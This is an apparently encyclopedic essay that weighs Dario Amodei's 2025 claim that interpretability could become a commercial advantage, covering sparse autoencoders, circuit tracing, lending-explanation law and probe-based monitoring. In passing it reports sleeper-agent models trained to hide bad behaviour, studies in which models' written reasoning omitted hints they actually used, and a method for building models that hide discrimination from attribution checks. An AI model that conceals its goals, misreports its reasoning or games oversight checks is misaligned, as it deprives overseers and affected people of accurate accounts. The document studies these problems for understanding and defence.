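# Dario Amodei's claim that interpretability can become a commercial advantage

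## What Amodei claimed in April 2025

Interpretability is research that tries to explain what an AI model does by studying its internal workings. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has had a team working on it since its early days. On 24 April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, arguing that people need to understand AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. Most of the essay is about safety, but two sentences late in it are about business. In the first, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "will be trying" to use interpretability commercially to gain "a unique advantage", above all in industries that especially value explanations of decisions. In the second, he told any competitor who didn't want that to happen to invest more in interpretability too.

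"Will be trying" is a statement of intent. Amodei did not say that Anthropic had such an advantage or expected one by any particular date. The remark opens with "If it helps" and directly follows a plea to Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on the research, so it reads as a dare to competitors at least as much as a business plan. Even as a dare, it commits him to the view that some buyers will choose a model because its maker can explain what it does, and that rival companies would mind losing those buyers enough to pay for research they would otherwise neglect.

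Some readers took Amodei's essay to show more than it did. A mid-2025 VentureBeat article for business readers concluded that leading laboratories were "providing strong evidence that interpretability could be a key differentiator". The essay gives plenty of evidence that the science was advancing, but none about what customers would buy.

### Why nobody can simply look up the reason

Amodei contrasts large language models, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, with ordinary software. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, a programmer wrote the code for that. The developers of a language model choose a general design and training data, then run a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Nobody writes a rule for summarising a financial document or can find one by reading the numbers afterwards. Amodei credits Chris Olah, an Anthropic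 co-founder and a pioneer of interpretability, with saying that developers grow these systems more than they build them.

Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers had Claude add 36 and 59 and then asked how it had reached 95. Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers found that it had actually used one path of computation to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out the last digit, then combined the two. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it names the causes that actually produced the output, and a model's own explanation isn't guaranteed to be faithful.

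### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to identify the concepts and computing steps inside a model. Early work on image models found single neurons (the small computing units that make up a network) that responded to recognisable things. One neuron detected cars, partly by using other neurons that detected wheels below the car. In language models, however, a typical neuron responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. This happens because a model can hold more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons in overlapping patterns, which is called superposition. A pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept is called a feature, and the difficulty is separating the features from one another.

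The tool behind the essay's most striking number is the sparse autoencoder. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. As the model processes each token (a word or part of one), the activity at its middle layer forms a long list of numbers, *x*. The autoencoder converts *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*ᵢ(*x*), none of them negative, and then tries to rebuild the original from them:

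$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction in the model's activity that represents feature *i*, and *b* is a constant. Training jointly minimizes the squared error between *x* and its reconstruction and a penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, which makes the result readable. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, out of as many as 34 million. A person or another AI model can then label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most.

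Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That figure is the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, which the researchers chose before training it. About 65% of the entries never became active over a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did. Templeton and colleagues report that the autoencoder's reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity at that layer, so up to 35% may have gone unexplained. Amodei acknowledged a larger gap, estimating that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Twelve million is a little over 1% of a billion.

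Researchers can also change a feature's strength while the model runs, which is called steering. In May 2024 Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and let the public talk to the altered model for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model, when asked how to spend ten dollars, usually recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The demonstration supported the researchers' label for the feature, because a feature that only correlated with mentions of the bridge would not have turned unrelated conversations towards it.

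A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a step of the model's computation. Circuits come closest to what the commercial claim needs, which is an explanation of why a model gave a particular answer. The essay gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic found that features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with the request for a capital to give Austin, rather than the model simply recalling a memorised answer. To test this reading, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the answer changed to Sacramento, which showed that the intermediate step affected the answer.

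The same publication describes the method's limits. Even on short, simple prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it showed might have been an artefact of the tools. A person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. This was the state of the art on 27 March 2025, four weeks before Amodei proposed to build a commercial advantage on such work.

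The essay never mentions probes, a much simpler technique. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity, such as whether the model is about to misbehave. Its makers have to decide in advance what to look for, and its output does not by itself explain how the model arrived at its answer. Anthropic had used probes in an April 2024 study of "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appeared. Deloitte's *Looking inside the LLM*, a 2025 brochure featuring Anthropic, cites that study and credits its "defection probes" with over 99% accuracy. A company might be able to sell the detection of bad behaviour long before it can sell explanations of a model's decisions.

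### The argument around the claim

Amodei's larger argument is that interpretability is in a race with model intelligence. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people not to understand how they work. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a checkup highly likely to reveal a wide range of faults, from a tendency to deceive to weaknesses that let users trick a model past its safeguards. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035.

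He also gave a nearer date, saying Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025), published the day after the essay, put this goal in its headline. The goal seems hard to reconcile with his bet. Detecting most problems may be a lower bar than a full MRI, or the company may have set a target that Amodei did not quite expect it to meet. The essay doesn't make clear which, and it gives no date for the commercial ambition.

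The MRI is also not obviously what a business customer would pay for. It looks for faults in a model as a whole, whereas an industry that has to explain its decisions needs the reasons for each output. The essay's evidence for the MRI is an exercise in which a "red team" planted a flaw in a model and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those teams made productive use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging for diagnosis, but it doesn't show how much the tools helped, and it is little evidence that they can explain individual decisions. The essay's relevant examples for that are circuits such as the Dallas one.

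Amodei linked safety to business by arguing that opacity loses sales. He wrote that companies do not use AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set the limits on its behaviour, and that in some cases, such as mortgage assessments, the law prevents its use. Better interpretability would help set bounds on a model's possible errors and so open those markets. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher whom VentureBeat interviewed about the essay, doubted that people must understand a model before they adopt it. In his view, people seldom demand full transparency of a technology before using it, and care more about whether it performs reliably in real conditions. Amodei has said something similar. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Fortune, explaining why safety work appealed to corporate customers. Testing and a clean record can give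 customers a good deal of trust in a model even if nobody has traced its circuits.

In a footnote to the essay, Amodei also wrote that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on interpretability results. He wanted interpretability to serve as an independent test of a model, and training the model to look right from the inside would undermine that test. This advice allows a company to explain an output to a customer, but not to train a model until its internal features look reassuring to customers.

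### What he asked of companies, researchers and governments

The essay's requests are specific, and they differ from group to group:

- Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which already had some interpretability work, should allocate more resources to it. The remark about a unique advantage belongs to this request.
- Academics and independent researchers should join the field, much of which does not need huge computing resources. Amodei singled out neuroscientists, who would find data far easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains.
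- Governments should require AI companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.
- Governments should also control exports of advanced chips to China. Amodei thought this could give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could "spend" on getting interpretability onto firmer ground.

Amodei's essay asks governments for disclosure rules and export controls but not for research funding, although a common summary says he urged them to invest in interpretability. He also opposed any law requiring companies to run MRI-style scans on their models, at least at that stage, because the practice was too undeveloped for anyone to say what the law should require. A month earlier, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he had described six proposals to the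 White House. They ranged from chip controls and government testing of models to energy supply, and didn't include funding for interpretability either. Others have argued for government help in speeding up the research, which may be one source of the confusion. One example is the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, which borrows Amodei's MRI comparison.

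Anthropic promised to "double down" on interpretability research and said it was investing in startups in the field. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic took part in a $50 million funding round for one of them, Goodfire.

### How his view of the commercial value changed

Amodei had spoken about the business value of interpretability several times in the ten months before the essay, though his claims did not grow steadily stronger. In June 2024, on the In Good Company podcast from the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund (*Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic*, 2024), he described the field as "just at the beginning of starting to have practical applications". He gave an example for investors, in which a model trained on past financial data may predict well only because it has memorised what happened, and interpretability might show whether it was remembering or reasoning. He also mentioned the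 European Union's right to an explanation, so the idea of selling to customers who are legally required to explain their decisions was not new in 2025. He guessed that researchers understood "maybe" 3% of how the models work.

By November 2024 he sounded less enthusiastic. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said that interpretability had had no commercial application for three or four years and still had none. He said Anthropic was running "early betas" and that "probably it will eventually" find a use. The competitive advantage he described in that interview was in recruiting, because the research attracted job candidates. Other companies then set up their own interpretability teams, partly to avoid looking irresponsible, and the advantage disappeared. Amodei said he was glad of this because it was good for the wider system.

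At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei again said that interpretability work had brought no commercial value for its first four years, and that value was just starting to appear, "a little bit in the distance". He said Anthropic had kept the team going because understanding these models is "a public good that benefits everyone", and had published all of the team's work so that others could benefit.

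The essay followed a month later. It mentions no product or customer, so his estimate of the existing value had hardly changed. But he had previously presented the research as a public good, and now he said Anthropic would also try to turn it to its own advantage, a prospect he used to goad competitors. These two purposes conflict, because the advantage stops being unique once rivals take his advice. Judging by his remarks in November, he would probably have counted that as a success. Anthropic voluntarily gave away part of its lead on 29 May 2025, when *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing the steps behind a model's output, for use on popular models whose weights anyone can download.

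Anthropic's material for business customers was also forward-looking. *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated sheet written some time after the Golden Gate demonstration, offers "Regulatory Readiness" to heavily regulated industries such as financial services, promising an audit trail that shows how a model produced a specific output. It also acknowledges that a lot of work remained before the techniques were practically viable. In Deloitte's brochure, which came out after the essay, Jonathan Dahlberg, who leads applied AI at Anthropic, said interpretability "will become essential" in regulated industries.

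## Explaining decisions where the law requires reasons

Mortgage lending is the most concrete example in Amodei's essay of a market closed to AI. He called the opacity of the models "literally a legal blocker to their adoption" because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. If he was right, a company that could explain its model would find customers who could not legally buy from anyone else. US lenders do have to give reasons when they turn someone down. But those reasons can be much simpler than an account of how a model works, and lenders were giving them decades before researchers began tracing circuits in models.

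### From a refused application to a list of reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination in lending, and since 1976 it has also given applicants who are refused credit a right to reasons. According to the legislative history in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, this was partly meant to teach applicants "where and how their credit status is deficient", for instance because they had recently changed jobs.

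Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the specific reasons or explains how to ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. It has to name the principal reasons, and the CFPB's official comments suggest that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) includes a sample form with tick-box reasons such as "Length of employment".

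The comments require the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can state "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If the age of the applicant's car was a real reason, the lender must name it even if its connection to repaying a loan is unclear. When a loan officer decides by judgment, the reasons must relate to the facts in the file that the officer actually reviewed, but the lender doesn't have to explain what happened in the officer's brain.

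### What regulators have said about complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender that cannot give them therefore cannot use the algorithm. A law-firm commentary on JD Supra noted that buying the model from another company is no excuse. This is the best legal support for Amodei's argument, because a bank that used Claude to decide on loans would need a way to find out why Claude had refused someone.

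The CFPB followed this with *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), under which lenders using AI could not rely on the tick-box reasons in the sample form if none of them accurately described the real reason. In both circulars, the CFPB took for granted that lenders could use AI and complex models as long as they could report the reasons correctly.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, 18 days after Amodei published his essay, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, which the law firm Morgan Lewis last updated in April 2026, still lists them as withdrawn and notes that the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. The withdrawal did not repeal the underlying duty. Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center pointed out that companies that ignore the law still risk private lawsuits, and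 that consumer lawyers can still cite the old guidance for its reasoning.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, according to GAO's report *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB's summary of the changes, *12 CFR Part 1002*, does not mention the adverse action notice, and the official comments in *Comment for 1002.9* still require accurate reasons. But the amendment removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately shut out a protected group. That test had given lenders a separate reason to find out what their models relied on. Even so, the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

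### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025, two months before Amodei's essay. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, because the customer could not understand them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation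 would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to most uses the Act classes as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. A person affected by a credit decision can ask the lender for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act also requires companies that build high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the businesses using them to interpret the output, but it doesn't prescribe circuit tracing or any other method.

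It is less clear when Article 86 will start to matter for lending. The Act originally set the date as 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal would not postpone Article 86 itself, but it would postpone the rules that class systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only those systems. On that timetable, applicants might be unable to use the new right before the end of 2027, though they already have the older one that the court interpreted.

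The US and EU rules both require the reasons a lender gives to be true of the particular decision, but neither requires the lender to know what happens inside a model.

### Why a convincing reason may be false

In the Lawfare podcast *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), Batson, an Anthropic researcher, distinguished explanation from interpretability. An explanation has to make sense to the listener, but it "doesn't even necessarily have to be" causally correct. Interpretability aims to describe the process itself, almost step by step. When Serena Williams misses a shot, a commentator might blame distraction or last week's injury. The equivalent of interpretability would describe where she put her foot, how her knee moved and which muscle fibres were slow to contract.

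Batson's comparison combines two differences between explanations, how detailed they are and whether they are true. The commentator could be right if Williams really was distracted and would otherwise have made the shot. His explanation would then be faithful without describing any anatomy, which is the kind of explanation lending law requires.

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was plausible but unfaithful, because it described carrying the one, which Claude had not done. Batson attributed the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to produce sums without scratch paper and learned separately, from human writing, how people describe addition.

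This example is less damning for a lender than it looks, because Claude misdescribed its method but correctly identified the numbers it had added, and Regulation B requires the factors rather than the method. It would be more serious if a model's explanation left out a factor that had changed its answer, and Anthropic tested for this in 2025. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Further training raised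 Claude's rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

A later experiment was more encouraging. In August 2025 the independent evaluator METR published *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which found that when models had to work through a hint before they could benefit from it, their reasoning revealed the hint in nearly every case. But a postcode or job title is more like the simple hints, because a model can react to it without working anything out and could easily fail to mention it. A bank that asked a language model why it had refused someone and copied the answer into the notice might well be giving a false reason.

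### One refusal, explained in three ways

Suppose a lender turns down a mortgage application using a scorecard, the simplest system available, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. The pass mark is 198, and the applicant scores 155.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment history | 60 | 62 | 2 | 85 | 25 |
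| Debt relative to income | 25 | 50 | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| Length of employment | 15 | 33 | 18 | 34 | 19 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 24 | 4 | 25 | 5 |
| Savings | 35 | 31 | −4 | 36 | 1 |
| Total | 155 | 200 | 45 | 235 | 80 |

Under the CFPB's comments, the lender may use either comparison to choose the reasons. The applicant's two largest shortfalls are in debt and length of employment when compared with people who just passed, and in debt and payment history when compared with all applicants. So even when every number is visible, the "principal" reasons depend partly on a convention that the regulation lets the lender choose. The scorecard can't capture combinations of factors unless someone builds them in, which may make it less accurate at predicting risk.

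A complex model can learn such combinations, but it has no column of points to read off. Lenders can instead calculate attribution scores after the fact, which divide a prediction among the inputs. A widely used method, SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, takes its formula from game theory:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

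Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have other applicants' values. The score *φ*ᵢ is the average change in *v*(*S*) from adding input *i* to *S*, over every possible order of adding the inputs.

In a simple example with two inputs, debt and length of employment, the average applicant has a 10% predicted risk of default. This applicant's debt alone would raise the risk to 14%, and their short employment alone would raise it to 12%, but together they raise it to 30%. The lender refuses anyone above 20%. Debt adds 4 points if it is counted first and 18 if it is counted second, so its score is the average, 11. Employment adds 2 or 16, so its score is 9. The two scores account for the whole 20-point rise, and the lender can name both factors in the notice.

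For the scorecard above, this calculation would give exactly the shortfalls in the last column, with the signs reversed. Attribution scores therefore extend a method that the official comments already accept. But they leave out a useful fact, which is that the applicant was refused because of the combination of debt and employment record. The applicant's risk would have been 12% with ordinary debt, or 14% with an ordinary employment record, and the lender would have approved the application in either case. The lender can find this out by rerunning the model with one fact changed, which is close to what the European judges suggested.

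Attribution can also mislead. The scores depend on the comparison group, and the calculation may feed the model combinations of facts that no real applicant has. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this second weakness. They built models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones used for the calculation, so the scores could hide the discrimination. One of their tests used German credit data. The CFPB similarly warned in its 2022 circular that after-the-fact methods only approximate a model. Lenders would still have to check the approximation, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

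The third possibility is a language model that reads the whole file and recommends refusal. Circuit tracing might show that a gap between jobs activated a feature for unstable employment, which then pushed the model towards refusing. Researchers could suppress the feature and see whether the recommendation changed. They might also find that the model was reacting to the applicant's neighbourhood, which nobody had thought to test. But in May 2025 Batson said that tracing worked on prompts of about a hundred words, in one of Anthropic's smaller models. A mortgage file is far longer. Even on short prompts, tracing captured only part of the computation. The rest could contain a principal reason for the refusal, which the law does not let the lender omit. Batson expected "some traction" on more complex decisions within a year or two.

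Batson also described cheaper checks that don't require looking inside the model. A lender can remove a fact from the file, run the same model again, and see whether the decision changes. It could also have one model write a statement of the relevant facts and a second model decide from that statement alone, which limits what the second can take into account. The first check can miss facts that matter only in combination, and Batson acknowledged that in the second, a biased first model could slant its statement. Still, removing a fact tests whether it affected the outcome, which a model's own account of its reasons does not.

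### How much of the legal obstacle is left

Newer rules also focus on the data that go into a decision. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. When the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr spoke about opaque lending models in 2023, the ABA Banking Journal (2023) quoted a definition of explainability that also concerned inputs, namely how well the bank can understand the way data and variables "inform the credit decisions".

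Amodei was therefore right about language models that decide mortgage applications. A lender can't lawfully let one refuse a mortgage without a reliable way to identify the principal reasons, and in 2025 circuit tracing could not identify them for a file of realistic length. But the law still allows AI in mortgage lending. Scorecards meet the requirement easily, and more complex models can meet it too if the lender checks the attribution scores. Interpretability would have to be cheaper or more accurate than these methods to give anyone a legal advantage. A bank can already use a language model to extract figures from an applicant's documents, then check the figures and leave the decision to a scorecard.

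## Whether interpretability has given anyone a product advantage

Besides explaining decisions to satisfy the law, companies might make money from interpretability by using it to limit a model's errors, detect misuse more cheaply, let customers adjust a model's behaviour, or extract scientific knowledge from models trained on biological and physical data. Companies have some results in all four areas. The savings from monitoring are the best documented, but they come from probes, which explain very little. As of late 2026, there is no public sign that Anthropic sells a feature that shows customers the internal causes of Claude's answers.

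### Limiting errors

Amodei hoped interpretability could set bounds on a model's errors. With such bounds, a bank or hospital would know the worst the model was likely to do. So far, companies have measured a fall in the average number of errors, which is a weaker result.

The clearest example comes from Goodfire, a startup Anthropic invested in. Goodfire says it halved AI hallucinations, or confident false statements, in one project (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes work of this kind by Goodfire's researchers. They trained probes on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B to flag claims the model was probably getting wrong, then trained the model further by rewarding it for correcting or withdrawing flagged claims. When the probes also ran while it answered, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate, and it did as well as before on standard benchmarks. Goodfire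 puts the cost per intervention at about a ninetieth of the cost of using another language model as a judge (*Understand and debug your AI model*).

Customers would welcome a 58% cut in false statements, but it doesn't guarantee an upper limit on errors. If a model made false statements in 100 of every 1,000 answers, 42 would remain, and nobody could say in advance which ones or how much harm they would do. A bank that could not tolerate one such error would still have to check every answer. The bank might also reduce errors by switching to a newer model or giving the model reference documents, but Goodfire's cost comparison doesn't cover those options.

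According to Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its models together with their training data, Goodfire has also predicted how preference training, which uses examples of better and worse answers, would change a model's behaviour. It traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes that preserved the broader gains from training. This could be valuable to a company that trains its own models, but a bank that pays to use Claude could not do the same because it has no access to the training examples.

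### Cheaper monitoring

AI companies screen conversations for dangerous requests, such as help with making weapons. They can have a second language model read every conversation, but this is expensive. A probe reuses activity the main model has already computed, so it adds very little work. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues found that probes recognised high-stakes conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

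Companies can put a probe in front of a more expensive classifier, which then reads only what the probe flags. The average cost of screening a conversation is

$$C = c_p + r\,c_m$$

where *c*ₚ is the cost of the probe, *c*ₘ the cost of the second classifier and *r* the share of conversations that the probe passes on. If the probe is nearly free and passes on 2%, the company pays about a fiftieth of what it would cost to run the second classifier on everything. The probe can afford to raise many false alarms, because the second classifier will clear them. But the second classifier never sees what the probe misses.

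Anthropic has published figures for a system of this type. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, described in early 2025, used separate models to screen prompts and answers. They added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and raised the share of ordinary requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a probe to screen all traffic and sent suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage. This cost about one-fortieth as much as running their large classifier on every exchange, and the system refused 0.05% of production traffic. Some of that saving comes from the two-stage design, which would work with any cheap first filter. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with six new probes for detecting misuse in cybersecurity.

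Google uses probes too. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues found that existing designs trained on short texts did badly on long ones. They developed designs that handled long texts better, and got the best accuracy with little compute by pairing probes with a language model. Their results informed the probes that Google deployed to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. The Japanese online retailer Rakuten has used Goodfire's probes to find personal information in messages to its AI agents.

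With probes, the developer spends less on computing and customers get fewer mistaken refusals. These are commercial benefits, but they are harder to call a unique advantage because Anthropic and Google both have them. A customer who receives a refusal triggered by a probe also learns nothing about how the model reached its other answers.

More elaborate tools have not clearly improved on plain probes either. In March 2025, a month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds that had not appeared in the training data. Simple probes on the model's raw activity were nearly perfect even on these unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used features from sparse autoencoders did noticeably worse on them. The team decided to give sparse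 autoencoders lower priority, but still thought they could help researchers who did not know what to look for in a model.

### Steering

Steering lets customers adjust a model's behaviour. The developer adds a multiple of a feature's direction *d* to the model's activations *x*, replacing *x* with *x* + *αd*, where a larger *α* gives a stronger effect. A company might in principle make a medical assistant more cautious or a tutor less prone to flattery.

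Writing an instruction in the prompt is a cheaper alternative, and it usually works better. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues tested ways of steering Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Prompting worked best, additional training came second, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. These models are small by current standards, but larger ones tend to follow instructions better, which makes prompting harder to beat.

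Steering also has side effects. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic's researchers adjusted 29 features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate adjustments could shift some of the model's answers without much damage to its abilities, but larger ones made it worse at ordinary tasks. Some features also changed biases unrelated to their labels. A customer paying to adjust gender bias would presumably not want the model to treat older people differently as a result.

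Steering may be more useful during training. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) describes steering two small open models towards an undesirable trait, such as flattery, while training them on data that tended to teach it. Because the steering already supplied the trait, the models learned less of it from the data and showed less of it once the steering stopped. They lost little general ability. A developer could sell a better-behaved model made this way, though its customers would not steer it themselves.

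### Scientific discovery

In science, an explanation can be the product. A model trained on DNA may have learned a pattern that no biologist knows, and a researcher who could extract it could then test it in the laboratory. Amodei gave DNA and protein models as an example of the value of interpretability, though not in his remark about a unique advantage.

SiliconANGLE names Prima Mente, a healthcare AI startup, as one of Goodfire's first customers. Prima Mente had built a model that analyzes DNA fragments circulating in the blood. In early 2026, Goodfire announced that the model relied heavily on fragment length to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from others. A simpler classifier based on that finding also worked on a separate group of patients. The finding gives researchers a lead, but turning it into a medical test would take larger clinical studies.

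Goodfire also reports that it gave a materials-design model feedback from the model's own internal activity and got about 30% more viable candidates with the target properties. The commercial value depends on how many of those candidates someone can make.

Goodfire has also partnered with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital and research group. Goodfire disclosed in its announcement that the clinic has a financial interest in the technology and will share in any revenue. The clinic's involvement is therefore weaker evidence of demand than an ordinary purchase would be.

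Easier methods such as prompting are a weaker objection here than they are to steering. A scientist can't prompt a model that reads only DNA to explain what it has learned, and so has to study the model some other way. But these models are specialised, and the company that can interpret them need not sell a chatbot. If interpreting them is profitable, Goodfire and its customers may well profit before Anthropic does.

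### How investors and OpenAI have valued Goodfire

Goodfire comes closest to showing whether interpretability can support a business by itself. The startup raised $50 million in 2025, less than a year after its founding, in a round that Anthropic joined, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Chowdhry's *Goodfire* (2026) reports that it raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The investors included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

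OpenAI then considered paying at least four times as much for all of Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer of 2026 trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from the inside.

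These prices reflect what investors and a possible buyer expected, which can differ greatly from what customers pay. Goodfire says it uses its platform for its own research and works with customers in a shared environment, so at least part of its business involves expert help as well as software. OpenAI's interest shows that a leading developer saw value in diagnosing a model's misbehaviour. This is demand for something like Amodei's MRI, but it comes from a company that builds models rather than one that has to explain decisions to its customers.

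### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its share prospectus on 26 October 2026, 18 months after the essay. The opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) present safety as part of the company's purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated mission of developing advanced AI responsibly. The company calls this structure "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. Some customers may trust Anthropic more because of that commitment, but a company could commit to responsible conduct without being able to interpret its models.

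Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, listed ten takeaways from Anthropic's S-1, none of which concerns interpretability. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also thought the company was playing down the dangers of AI and trying to sound as normal as possible.

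The sales figures suggest explanations other than interpretability for Anthropic's growth. In *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Rijo (2026) reports that 11,900 customers spent more than $100,000, while people who used Claude Enterprise for work other than coding averaged under $75 a month. The low average suggests that coding brings in much more per user. However, it excludes banks that build Claude into their own software, so demand from regulated industries may still matter. Price is another selling point, since Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by 40% compared with Opus 5.

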